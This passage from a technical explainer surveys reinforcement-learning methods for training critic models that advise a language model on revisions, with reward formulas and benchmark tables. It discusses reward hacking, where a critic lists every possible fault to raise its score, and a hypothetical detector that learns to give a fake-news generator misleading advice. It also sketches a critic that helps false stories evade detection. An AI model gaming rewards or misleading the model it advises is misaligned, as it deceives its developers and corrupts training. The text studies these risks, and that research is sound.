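A developer can train a critic to avoid these failures, but has to decide what to reward. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023) rewarded the critic for the quality of the revisions that followed its advice. The small critic first learned to imitate written critiques, then was trained by reinforcement learning with PPO. It commented on drafts by GPT-3, which then revised them. GPT-3 was more than 200 times as large as the critic and was not trained further. For summaries and plans, the reward measured how many words and phrases the revision shared with a reference text. On some measures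 of text similarity, the revisions were up to 10% better than those from other ways of producing critiques.

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, extended this approach to tasks without a reference text. Their method, RCO, has the original model write five revisions after each critique. A judge model compares each revision $y_j$ with the original draft $y_0$, and the critique's reward is

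$$\text{CU}(c)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\text{PS}(y_j,y_0)$$

where $M$ is the number of revisions and PS is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. For comparison, the researchers trained critics on which of two critiques a judge preferred, without looking at any revisions. The table averages their results over five critics, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training of the critic | Revisions preferred to the original (%) | Rating of the revisions (1–10) |
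|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.7 | 6.08 |
| On critiques that a judge preferred | 73.3 | 6.11 |
| On how much the critiques improved drafts | 81.0 | 6.44 |

Critiques that a judge rated highly hardly improved the revisions. GPT-4 and the judge used in training might share a bias toward certain kinds of revision, as the writer and judge did in the essay experiment. But RCO also raised accuracy on mathematics, programming and question answering, where the researchers could check the answers.

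### Advice without judgement, and judgement without advice

Rewarding only the revision is not enough, because the critic also has to recognize when a draft needs no change. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested three such rewards on school mathematics problems. The first was 1 if the revised answer was correct and 0 if not. The second subtracted the original answer's score from that. These two rewards made critics too conservative, so they protected correct answers but also encouraged the model to leave wrong ones unchanged.

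Both rewards probably failed in the same way because the critique can't affect the original score, so subtracting that score only changes the baseline. A third reward gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right one. It made critics too aggressive, so they corrected more errors but also made more right answers wrong.

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 answers are right, and revision fixes six and breaks nine. Under the first reward, these revisions earn 67 points, while leaving every answer alone earns 70. Under the third, the revisions earn 6 points for the corrections and $61\times0.2=12.2$ for the right answers that survive, or 18.2 in total, while leaving every answer alone earns 14. The critic therefore learns to discourage changes under the first reward and to demand them under the third, without becoming better at judging both right and wrong answers in either case.

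Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages:

1. The critic judges whether the original answer is right, and gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct.
2. The critic also gets a reward if the revised answer is right. The training program keeps a smaller reward for correct verdicts and penalizes the critic for moving too far from its behaviour at the end of the first stage.

Apart from that penalty, the reward in the second stage is

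$$r = r_{\text{refine}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{verdict}}$$

The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter critic and a model of the same size that had learned to follow critiques. The third row is CTRL, an earlier method that rewards the critic based only on the revision.

| Training of the critic | MATH: right after revision (%) | MATH: correct verdicts (%) | GSM8K: right after revision (%) | GSM8K: correct verdicts (%) |
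|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic or revision | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – |
| Imitating example critiques | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
| Reward for the revision only | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

The gain on a third test, AQuA, was small (65.8% compared with 65.0% for CTRL). Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the main results, since critique and revision were more efficient than a majority vote among three times as many independent answers.

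With a 3-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 48.6% on MATH. The score fell to 47.6% without the first stage, to 47.3% without the second stage's safeguards for correct verdicts, and to 45.9% when training stopped after the first stage. The critic had to learn to give useful advice as well as to judge correctly.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) started from the problem that a critic can judge answers accurately yet do little to improve them. They trained a 14-billion-parameter critic to imitate a stronger model's critiques, which raised the accuracy of its verdicts on AIME 2025 answers from 51.8% to 80.6%. But its critiques raised a Qwen model's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. The critic often reached correct verdicts through superficial reasoning and gave vague advice.

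Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts, which raised accuracy after revision to 18.5%. In a further stage, when the critic recognized a wrong answer, it earned an extra reward equal to the share of resulting revisions that were correct, which raised accuracy to 21.2%. The extra reward had less effect on a stronger reasoning model, raising accuracy from 55.1% to 56.3% on AIME 2025 but lowering it from 73.5% to 72.8% on AIME 2024.

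### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

A reward for correct verdicts can still reinforce unsound critiques, because the critic may guess right. Wang and colleagues therefore used critiques written by people as a check. A language model extracts the main points from the human critique and from the model's, and measures how well they match with F1, which penalizes both missing and superfluous points. The judge in training gets the reward

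$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1 & \text{if only the verdict is right}\\ 1+\lambda & \text{if the critique matches too}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Measuring only how many human points the critique covered tended to cause reward hacking. That measure doesn't penalize extra points, so a critic could raise its score by listing every possible fault.

Language models were better at judging whether a critique was sound when they compared its main points with a human critique than when they judged it directly. On 49 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the comparison raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 73% to 92% and GPT-5 mini's from 49% to 86%.

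Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained another model to predict this reward for examples without one. They kept updating it during training because the judge's critiques changed. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge chose the better answer 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% when it trained on verdicts alone. (The paper gives an overall figure of 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.)

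The difference was larger when the two judges served as reward models for training another language model. The model trained with the new judge won 52.3% of comparisons, compared with 39.4% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge. Better reasons therefore seem to make a judge more useful for training than we would expect from its accuracy alone.

All of these methods use a scalar reward to train the critic, although its output is text. CriticGPT was also trained against a reward model that predicted contractors' ratings. A generator that learns only from critiques may therefore still depend on a scalar reward, and any bias in that reward can reach the generator through the critiques.

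### When the detector writes the critique

The critics described so far are rewarded when their advice works, but a detector rewarded for catching fakes benefits when its advice fails. If $R(y')$ is 1 when the revised fake gets through and 0 when it doesn't, a helpful critic maximizes $R(y')$, while the detector maximizes $1-R(y')$. The detector can be trained as in *Critique-RL*, with the reward reversed.

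Training can reward a detector for misleading critiques only if the reward depends on what the generator does after reading them. A detector that learns only from labels on finished drafts gets no reward for misleading advice. The danger arises when one model produces both verdicts and critiques and is rewarded for the total number of fakes it catches over several rounds.

The most effective bad advice might look sensible. For example, the detector could tell the generator to give the exact minute when the ferry company issued its statement. That detail would seem to make a report more credible, but genuine reports seldom include it, so the detector could flag every story that does. It would catch nearly all the fakes in the training loop without getting better at detecting any others. A developer could expose this by testing the detector on fakes from a generator that has never read its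 critiques.

The detector is less able to mislead with its score than with its critique. If it gives a fake a 0.9 probability of being genuine instead of 0.12, its loss on that fake rises from 0.13 to about 2.3. A false critique doesn't raise its loss unless the training program also checks the critique. A generator should ignore advice from a detector whose critiques aren't checked, but the experiments with misleading critiques suggest that language models would often follow it.

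RADAR avoids the problem because its critic, a frozen copy of the generator's base model, gets no reward from either side. Its results therefore can't show whether a detector would learn to mislead the generator. Results from the other fake-news systems can't show this either, because their critics got no reward for catching later fakes. The theory of learning from critiques assumes unbiased feedback, so it doesn't cover this case.

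One alternative is to train a critic on the generator's side with the two rewards from *Critique-RL*. The critic would first learn to predict whether the detector will catch a draft, and then to give advice that helps the revision evade detection. It would need regular retraining as the detector changed. The program would also have to confirm that each revision was still false.

### A wrong score and a wrong critique

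A single wrong critique is easier to notice than a single wrong score, because a reader can compare the critique's claims with the story. Over thousands of drafts, scores are easier to check, because a program can compute the detector's ROC-AUC, while checking critiques takes people or another model. GPT-5 mini did no better than chance at checking them when it had no human critique for comparison.

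Occasional wrong scores do limited harm if they are random. Suppose a pass-or-fail detector gives the opposite verdict a fraction $e$ of the time. A draft that should pass with probability $p$ then gets an average score of

$$e+(1-2e)\,p$$

With $e=0.2$, the gap between drafts that should pass 60% and 20% of the time shrinks from 40 points to 24. The better draft still scores higher on average, so the generator learns more slowly but in the right direction. Systematic errors are worse. If the detector always favours long sentences, the generator exploits that preference more as it trains.

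Wrong critiques don't cancel out in this way when the generator follows each one. A false complaint about the inspector can change the whole next draft, and a stored one can change many drafts. But a developer can delete a bad critique from a prompt or memory, while a bad weight update is hard to undo.

The score can't offset a wrong critique when both reflect the same error. In the essay experiment, the same judge supplied the critiques and the scores, so it rewarded the writer for following its bad advice.
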